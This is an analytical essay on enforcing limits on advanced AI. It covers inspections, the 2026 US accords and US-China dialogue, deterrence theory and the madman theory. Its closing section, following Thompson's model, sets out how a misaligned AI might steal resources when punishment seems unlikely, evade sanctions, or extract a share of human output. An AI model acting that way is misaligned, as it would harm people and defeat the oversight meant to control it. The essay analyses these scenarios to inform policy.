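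Technical progress could also weaken inspections. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can tell whether a data centre is training a new model much more easily than whether an existing model is doing forbidden research. They are unsure how well anyone could monitor such research, which matters more as models become more capable. They also warn that a few researchers with ordinary computers might find a different way to build AI. Sudden advances are also possible within the present method. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, a design for AI models introduced in 2017, cut the computing needed about sevenfold in one step. Devices built into chips might eventually let inspectors check the chips remotely, but secure versions could take two to five years to develop.

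Such doubts lead some writers to prefer steering the development of AI to restricting what it can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that this may be more feasible. Governments would need less intrusive inspections, but they would be accepting the technology that MIRI thinks nobody can yet build safely.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

Neither draft was close to adoption in December 2026. Governments had agreed to talk about AI and companies had promised to monitor themselves, but nobody had agreed to stop developing it at any level of capability.

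On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now. An official American announcement about superintelligence may therefore concern any AI system.

On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it morally binding, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), which adds that he does not share the fear of losing control of AI and thinks nobody can hold back its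 development.

Administration officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

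Auditors may discover problems that a company would have missed or kept quiet. But the accord doesn't ban any particular system or set a penalty, so a company that built superintelligence would not necessarily break it. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter point out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That could eventually matter in court, but only after someone had been harmed.

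The United States and China agreed in September to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik). He also warned that neither country should have illusions about their differences over AI (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

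Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi had called on the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts and Bessent's statement that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The agreement covers how armed forces use AI but does not limit how capable either country can make it.

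Scher and colleagues nevertheless recommend a warning channel as one early step, and they expect any agreement to begin with modest measures to build trust. The channel could help prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. To enforce a limit on AI, the two governments would also have to decide what to forbid and let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

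## Does deterrence work only on actors who respond to costs?

People who favour attacking a weapons programme often say that threats cannot restrain the leaders behind it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Deterrence works only by changing the costs and chances that an actor expects.
2. Some actors do not change course when these change.
3. Deterrence therefore cannot stop those actors.
4. A ban therefore needs physical prevention against them.

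### Objections to each step

A ban can restrain people without making them expect a penalty. In Price's account, the taboo on poison gas made its use a mark of barbarism, however the enemy might respond. Defenders of the argument can answer that disgrace is a cost too. But if everything that changes an actor's mind counts as a cost, the claim that deterrence works only on actors who respond to costs is true by definition and rules nothing out. The claim is more informative if "costs" means only the harm that someone threatens to inflict. It is then true of threats, and is consistent with governments such as New Zealand's complying for other reasons.

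Actors who ignore consequences altogether are hard to find. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel, Assad switched from sarin to chlorine, Saddam pulled back from Kuwait's border in 1994, and Iran accepted a ceasefire in 1988. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders are better candidates, but for years they had little reason to expect punishment. A ruler has to keep his allies loyal and notice plots against him, which someone who ignored consequences probably couldn't do for long. The founder of a small sect can manage without those skills, so such indifference is more plausible in sects than in states.

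Even a leader who cannot be deterred may depend on people who fear punishment. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, used front companies to buy its chemicals from suppliers with reputations to lose. Threats can sometimes stop such a leader by deterring the people he relies on, but they would do little to stop someone who could work alone.

The last step leaves out persuasion, which can change what an actor believes or wants. The leader who accepts a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone may stop if scientists convince him that the chance is 50 per cent. Governments also have to know that an actor ignores costs before they use force for that reason, and they can be wrong. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 after its leaders had argued that deterrence might fail against Saddam, who no longer had the weapons they feared.

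Mistakes about whether an actor responds to costs often start with a failed threat. The threatener concludes that the target ignores costs, although the threat could have failed for several other reasons.

### Four meanings of "irrational"

Threats are useless in principle only against a leader who doesn't care what happens. Outsiders who call a leader irrational may mean this, but they may also mean that he wants unusual things, holds false beliefs about the threat, or has lost control of his subordinates.

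In this example, an ordinary actor values breaking a ban at 100 and would lose 200 if other governments punished it. It puts the chance of punishment at 0.6 if it breaks the ban and at zero if it complies. It complies because the expected loss from punishment, 120, is greater than the 100 it would gain. The table changes one thing about this actor at a time.

| Actor | Value of breaking the ban | Penalty in its eyes | Chance it expects | Expected penalty | What would deter it |
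|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | this threat already does |
| Unusual aims | 300 | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | a penalty above 500 |
| False beliefs | 100 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | learning that the chance is above 0.5 |
| Leader without control | 100 | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | a separate threat to his subordinates |
| Indifferent | 100 | 0 | any | 0 | no threat |

Someone with unusual aims may still care about something an enforcer can threaten. For example, a threat of war would only encourage someone who wants a holy war, but he may still fear that the enforcer would destroy his shrines.

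False beliefs are, in principle, easier to correct. Saddam backed down in 1994 once he had reason to think the Americans would fight.

A leader can also respond to a threat while his subordinates do not. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, where Nikita Khrushchev was trying to avoid a war. A threat to the leader still gives him a reason to tighten his control over his subordinates. An enforcer can also threaten them directly, as President George W. Bush did in March 2003 when he warned Iraqi officers that following orders would be no defence against prosecution for war crimes.

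Raising a penalty or its likelihood does not deter an actor who is indifferent to every penalty. This indifference may be temporary. A man in a rage may ignore a threat that he would have taken seriously an hour earlier, so keeping weapons out of his immediate reach may be enough to stop him.

The row for unusual aims also describes an ordinary government that stands to gain 300. North Korea's leaders, for example, had an ordinary motive for accepting sanctions in return for a nuclear weapon, which they thought would keep them in power.

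### Fear, wishful thinking and losses

Political scientists who studied leaders' decisions found that sane people often misread threats. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis argued that leaders fit new information to their existing beliefs. They tend to see an opponent as more hostile and more unified than it is, and assume their own peaceful intentions are obvious. An enforcer who plans no invasion may therefore not realise that his target expects one. In the compliance condition, the target's q is then higher than the enforcer thinks, and a new threat may raise it further.

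Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein developed this criticism in *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985). Lebow argued that leaders under heavy political pressure persuade themselves that a risky plan will work because they cannot bear the alternatives. One of his examples was Argentina's military government, which faced an economic crisis and growing protests when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. It expected Britain to accept the loss, but Britain sent a fleet to retake the islands.

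Stein's study of Egypt describes a different problem. President Anwar Sadat knew that Israel had the stronger army, but he found Israel's occupation of the Sinai peninsula intolerable. His generals avoided much of Israel's advantage by planning a limited attack across the Suez Canal under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles. Israel's strength influenced how Egypt attacked in 1973 but did not prevent the attack.

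Sadat's choice fits a finding from laboratory psychology. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble has the larger expected loss, 3,200, but 92 per cent chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80 per cent preferred the certain 3,000. Their prospect theory explains this by supposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually what they already have, and take more risks to avoid losses.

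This could make compellence especially difficult. Suppose a government would lose 100 by dismantling its programme, while refusing would carry a 55 per cent chance of losing 200. Refusing has the larger expected loss, 110, so a leader trying to minimise expected losses would give in. But a leader who chose as most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did might refuse, for the 45 per cent chance of losing nothing. The enforcers could raise the threatened penalty, or offer something that made giving up the programme look less like a loss.

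It is hard to know how far laboratory results apply to governments. The subjects chose between imaginary sums of money, whereas leaders have advisers and months to think. Outsiders also cannot easily tell what a leader regards as his starting point, and a theorist who chooses it afterwards can explain almost any decision. Another objection, which Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal raised in 1989, is that case studies of deterrence mostly examine crises, so they leave out the governments that a threat discouraged from starting one. Miller found the same bias in the record of sanctions.

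These studies still make a failed threat weaker evidence that its target didn't care about the costs. Sadat and the Argentine generals both cared about losing, but Sadat thought doing nothing was worse, and the generals misjudged the danger. Lebow and Stein concluded that governments should often combine threats with reassurance, because a heavier threat can increase the fear driving the other side.

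### Carrying out a threat that has failed

The enforcer may respond to costs too. If it weighs them as carefully as it expects its target to, it may have no reason to carry out its threat.

Suppose an enforcer would lose 300 units from a violation. If it retaliated afterwards, it would lose another 100 and undo none of the damage. Once the violation has happened, the enforcer loses 300 if it does nothing and 400 if it retaliates, so it does nothing. The target can work this out in advance and ignore the threat.

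In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) examines a moral version of this problem, in which a defender can prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people. Carrying out the retaliation would be wrong, and so would intending it. But forming the intention would probably prevent the attack, and then nobody would suffer the retaliation either, so Kavka thought that forming it could be right.

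Kavka also argued that a rational and good person could not form the intention to retaliate, because he would know that he had no good reason to act on it. To prevent the attack, he would have to corrupt himself into someone who would retaliate. In his later book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka remarks that such "evil" intentions may prevent serious offences without harming anyone.

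Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle removes the moral question. A billionaire offers a man a million dollars if, at midnight, he intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make him ill for a day. The billionaire will pay in the morning, whether or not the man later drinks it. By the afternoon, the man will have no reason to drink. He knows this at midnight, so it is hard to see how he could sincerely intend to do it.

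The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that a rational agent should judge a threat and its execution together. Suppose that the enforcer loses 300 if the target violates the ban, or 400 if the enforcer also retaliates. The target has a 60 per cent chance of violating the ban if it expects no retaliation, but only a 10 per cent chance if it is sure of retaliation. Without the threat, the enforcer's expected loss is 0.6 × 300 = 180. With a threat that it is certain to carry out, the expected loss is 0.1 × 400 = 40. On Gauthier's view, it is rational for the enforcer to adopt the threat, and therefore also rational to retaliate if the threat fails.

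According to Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), Gauthier thought that if making a threat was rational, carrying it out needed no further justification. Kavka and David Lewis disagreed, treating the two as separate questions. In the example, the reduction from 180 to 40 comes entirely from what the target believes beforehand. Once the target has violated the ban, that benefit is gone, and retaliation only adds another loss of 100.

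Lewis also doubted that real governments needed to solve the paradox. His essay *Devil's Bargains* suggests that a government might deter an enemy without intending to retaliate. An enemy that sees a large nuclear arsenal can't be sure that its owner will hold back, and that doubt may be enough to deter it. President George H. W. Bush relied on something similar in 1991, when he let Saddam fear a nuclear response that Bush had privately ruled out.

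Gauthier later changed his mind about threats. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) tests, roughly, whether carrying out a plan leaves the agent better off than if he had never adopted it. An enforcer whose threat has failed does not pass this test, because it loses 400 by retaliating but would have lost at most 300 had it never made the threat.

A promise can pass the same test. Suppose the enforcer promised to lift sanctions if the target disarmed, and the target has disarmed. Lifting the sanctions would leave the enforcer with a loss of 50, much less than the 180 it expected to lose without a deal. It therefore has reason to keep the promise, even though breaking it would avoid the loss. If Gauthier is right, a rational enforcer should find it easier to justify keeping its promises than carrying out its punishments. Governments do not always keep such promises. In 2018 the United States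 withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and reimposed the sanctions it had lifted.

MacIntosh, a later critic, rejects this difference between threats and promises. He argues that if forming such an intention would serve an agent's aims, the agent should first change those aims so that acting on the intention would serve the new ones. An enforcer that came to value punishing violators for its own sake would have a reason to retaliate after its threat failed. Public anger can similarly give a government a reason to retaliate, although the public may also demand more than the government threatened.

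Enforcers have more practical ways to make their threats credible. A law can impose a penalty automatically, as the American aid laws of the 1970s did in part. Retaliation may also benefit the enforcer later if other governments are watching. In the example, if retaliating has a 50 per cent chance of preventing another violation that would cause a loss of 300, the enforcer accepts a loss of 100 to avoid an expected loss of 150. This reason to retaliate disappears when nobody expects another violation, as after a nuclear war or the creation of an uncontrollable superintelligence.

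The paradox also applies only to threats of punishment. An enforcer that bombs a half-built plant may prevent the violation it fears, so it can have a good reason to act even after its warnings have failed. This is one advantage of threatening to destroy a project over threatening to punish the violator afterward.

### The madman theory

If a leader seems irrational, an enemy might fear that he will carry out a threat even without a good reason to. Schelling made this point, and so did the strategist Daniel Ellsberg in a 1959 lecture. Ellsberg argued that when war would be ruinous, a blackmailer is more likely to get his way if he is "convincingly mad". He later said he had meant this as a warning about America's adversaries rather than advice to its presidents.

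Richard Nixon named the idea in 1968, when he told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 he raised the alert level of some American nuclear forces to alarm North Vietnam's Soviet allies. *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025) reports that the Soviet government noticed the alert but couldn't tell what it meant. Some evidence suggests that the Soviets connected it with their own border conflict with China.

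The political scientist Roseanne McManus has done the most systematic work on whether such behaviour succeeds. *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus 2019) distinguishes leaders who seem to have extreme aims from those who seem not to weigh consequences at all. It also distinguishes apparent madness confined to certain issues or provocations from apparent madness that is part of a leader's character. McManus expects apparent madness to help a leader if it is limited but hurt him if it is general, because an opponent has little reason to give in to someone who may attack anyway.

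Her example of limited madness is Hitler in 1938. British officials privately called him mad or half mad, but some believed his extreme aims were limited to uniting ethnic Germans and hoped that giving him part of Czechoslovakia would bring peace. They were wrong, but their belief helped him win the concession. By contrast, the Reagan administration thought Muammar Gaddafi was erratic by nature, and the George W. Bush administration thought Saddam always wanted more, so concessions seemed unlikely to bring safety in either case.

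The compliance condition gives the same result. Suppose defying a leader is worth 100 to his opponent, and his attack would inflict a loss of 200. If he seems sane, the opponent may put p, the chance that he attacks if defied, at only 0.2. Its expected loss from defiance is then 40, so it defies him. If he seems mad about this one dispute, p may rise to 0.7 while q, the chance that he attacks even if the opponent gives way, stays at zero. The expected loss from defiance is then 140, so the opponent gives way. If he seems mad about everything, p may be 0.9 but q may be 0.5. Giving way then reduces the expected loss by only 0.4 × 200 = 80, which is less than the 100 that defiance is worth, so the opponent defies him.

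McManus acknowledges that four historical cases cannot establish how often this happens, so she also measured leaders' reputations from news reports and compared them with records of military disputes. A correction, McManus (2020), *Crazy Like a Fox*, covers 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders and 759 disputes. Other countries were more likely to challenge leaders with strong reputations for madness, and more likely to respond militarily when those leaders started disputes.

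The one exception McManus found was that a slight reputation for madness seemed to help leaders whose countries held less than about 40 per cent of the two countries' combined military power. This finding comes from the corrected figures, because the original article miscoded relative military power. She thinks strong countries gain less because their opponents have more reason to fear a later attack.

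McManus also found that leaders with strong reputations for madness were less likely than others to respond militarily when someone else started a dispute. If they ignored costs, one would expect them to respond more often. But the result depends on her threshold for a strong reputation, and it is in the opposite direction when she counts only the most extreme 5 per cent. News reports also record how journalists and officials described a leader, which may have little to do with how he made decisions.

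Experiments have given the madman theory slightly more support. *Madman or Mad Genius* (Schwartz 2023) reports five survey experiments in which apparent madness gave a leader limited advantages over foreign adversaries but significantly hurt the leader politically at home. Surveys can isolate the effect of a reputation better than the historical record can, although respondents do not face the consequences of their decisions.

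President Trump has used the madman theory openly. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) contrasts this with Nixon's selective, secret use of it. Fortune (2026) argues that unpredictability loses its force once opponents expect it, and that it gave Trump no lasting leverage over Iran. Seitz and Talmadge add that his retreats on tariffs made him look reckless but still sensitive to costs.

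The greater danger in enforcing a weapons ban is that the target comes to fear attack whether or not it complies. McManus (2025), in *The Limits of the Madman Theory*, predicted that Iran and North Korea would be less willing to give up their nuclear programmes if they thought Trump might try to overthrow them. Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors to its bombed sites is consistent with that prediction, though Iran had other reasons to refuse.

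### When the actor is an AI system

Threats might also have to restrain an AI system rather than the people who built it. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) uses an economic model to examine when they could. The system in the model is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with what humans want, and it gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it.

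If the system steals the zinc, humans can accept the loss or punish the system, for example by taking back the zinc, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. Suppose that buying the zinc is worth 60 to the system and stealing it is worth 100, but that the system loses 50 if humans punish the theft. Humans would lose 80 by accepting the theft and 30 by punishing it, so they would punish it. The system can foresee this, so it would buy the zinc. If humans would lose 120 by punishing the theft, they would accept it, and the system would steal.

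In Thompson's model, an AI system behaves well without caring about anyone. Thompson argues that it will look for the most efficient way to achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is, and that a credible sanction makes trade more efficient than theft. Even a system with the very unusual aim of making endless paperclips still responds to costs in this model.

The conclusion holds only if humans notice the theft, know which system committed it, and are strong enough to punish that system. The system must also want something that humans can take away, and it must predict their response correctly. If the system in the example thought it might escape detection, it would buy the zinc only if it put the chance of punishment, p, above about 27 per cent. Above that level, the average value of theft, 100 × (1 − p) − 50 × p, is less than the 60 it would get from buying.

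The system would also need assurance that humans won't punish it if it behaves well. Suppose it expects a 60 per cent chance of punishment if it steals, so theft is worth 10 to it. If it also expects a 50 per cent chance that humans will impose the same loss of 50 however well it behaves, buying the zinc is worth only 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 50 = 5, so it steals. Developers who routinely shut down or retrain their systems might find it hard to make a promise that such a system would believe.

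Thompson accepts that sanctions fail against a system far stronger than any government, since it could evade or reverse them, but he thinks other incentives might restrain it. If several powerful systems competed, humans could move their production away from whichever took the most. A single dominant system might take a regular share of what humans make rather than seize everything, because people with nothing would stop producing.

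An AI system might, for example, be able to seize either 100 units this year and 20 in each later year, or 60 every year. It would choose the second option if it valued a unit next year at more than half a unit now. Thompson expects a system with no natural lifespan to be patient enough, and warns that designing AI to care only about the short term could make it more predatory. He argues that even a system with only one opportunity to steal might pay in advance if people refused to produce more than they needed to survive.

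All of this assumes that human work is worth more to the system than the resources people use. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone better at every task can gain by leaving some work to others. But that does not guarantee the others can earn enough to live on. Horses could still do useful work after tractors arrived, yet farmers stopped keeping most of them. A system that could replace human workers might likewise prefer to use their land and electricity itself. Thompson suggests that humans could bribe a self-sufficient system to limit the harm it causes, but they would need to offer something it valued and have a reason to trust it.

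Sanctions cannot deter a system that can defeat all of them. Even if it calculates perfectly and dislikes losses as much as anyone, it estimates the probability of punishment as zero, so a heavier penalty changes nothing. Threats therefore have to deter the governments, companies and engineers who could build such a system before they build it, while they still have money, freedom or power to lose.

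Enforcers also have to penalise attempts to build the system, such as an illegal training run or a hidden data centre, because after a success there may be nobody left who can impose a penalty. Builders who wrongly believe they can control the system may see a large gain and little danger, and only a heavy and very likely penalty would outweigh that gain. If the threat of a penalty doesn't deter them, enforcers can still take away their chips before the system is finished.
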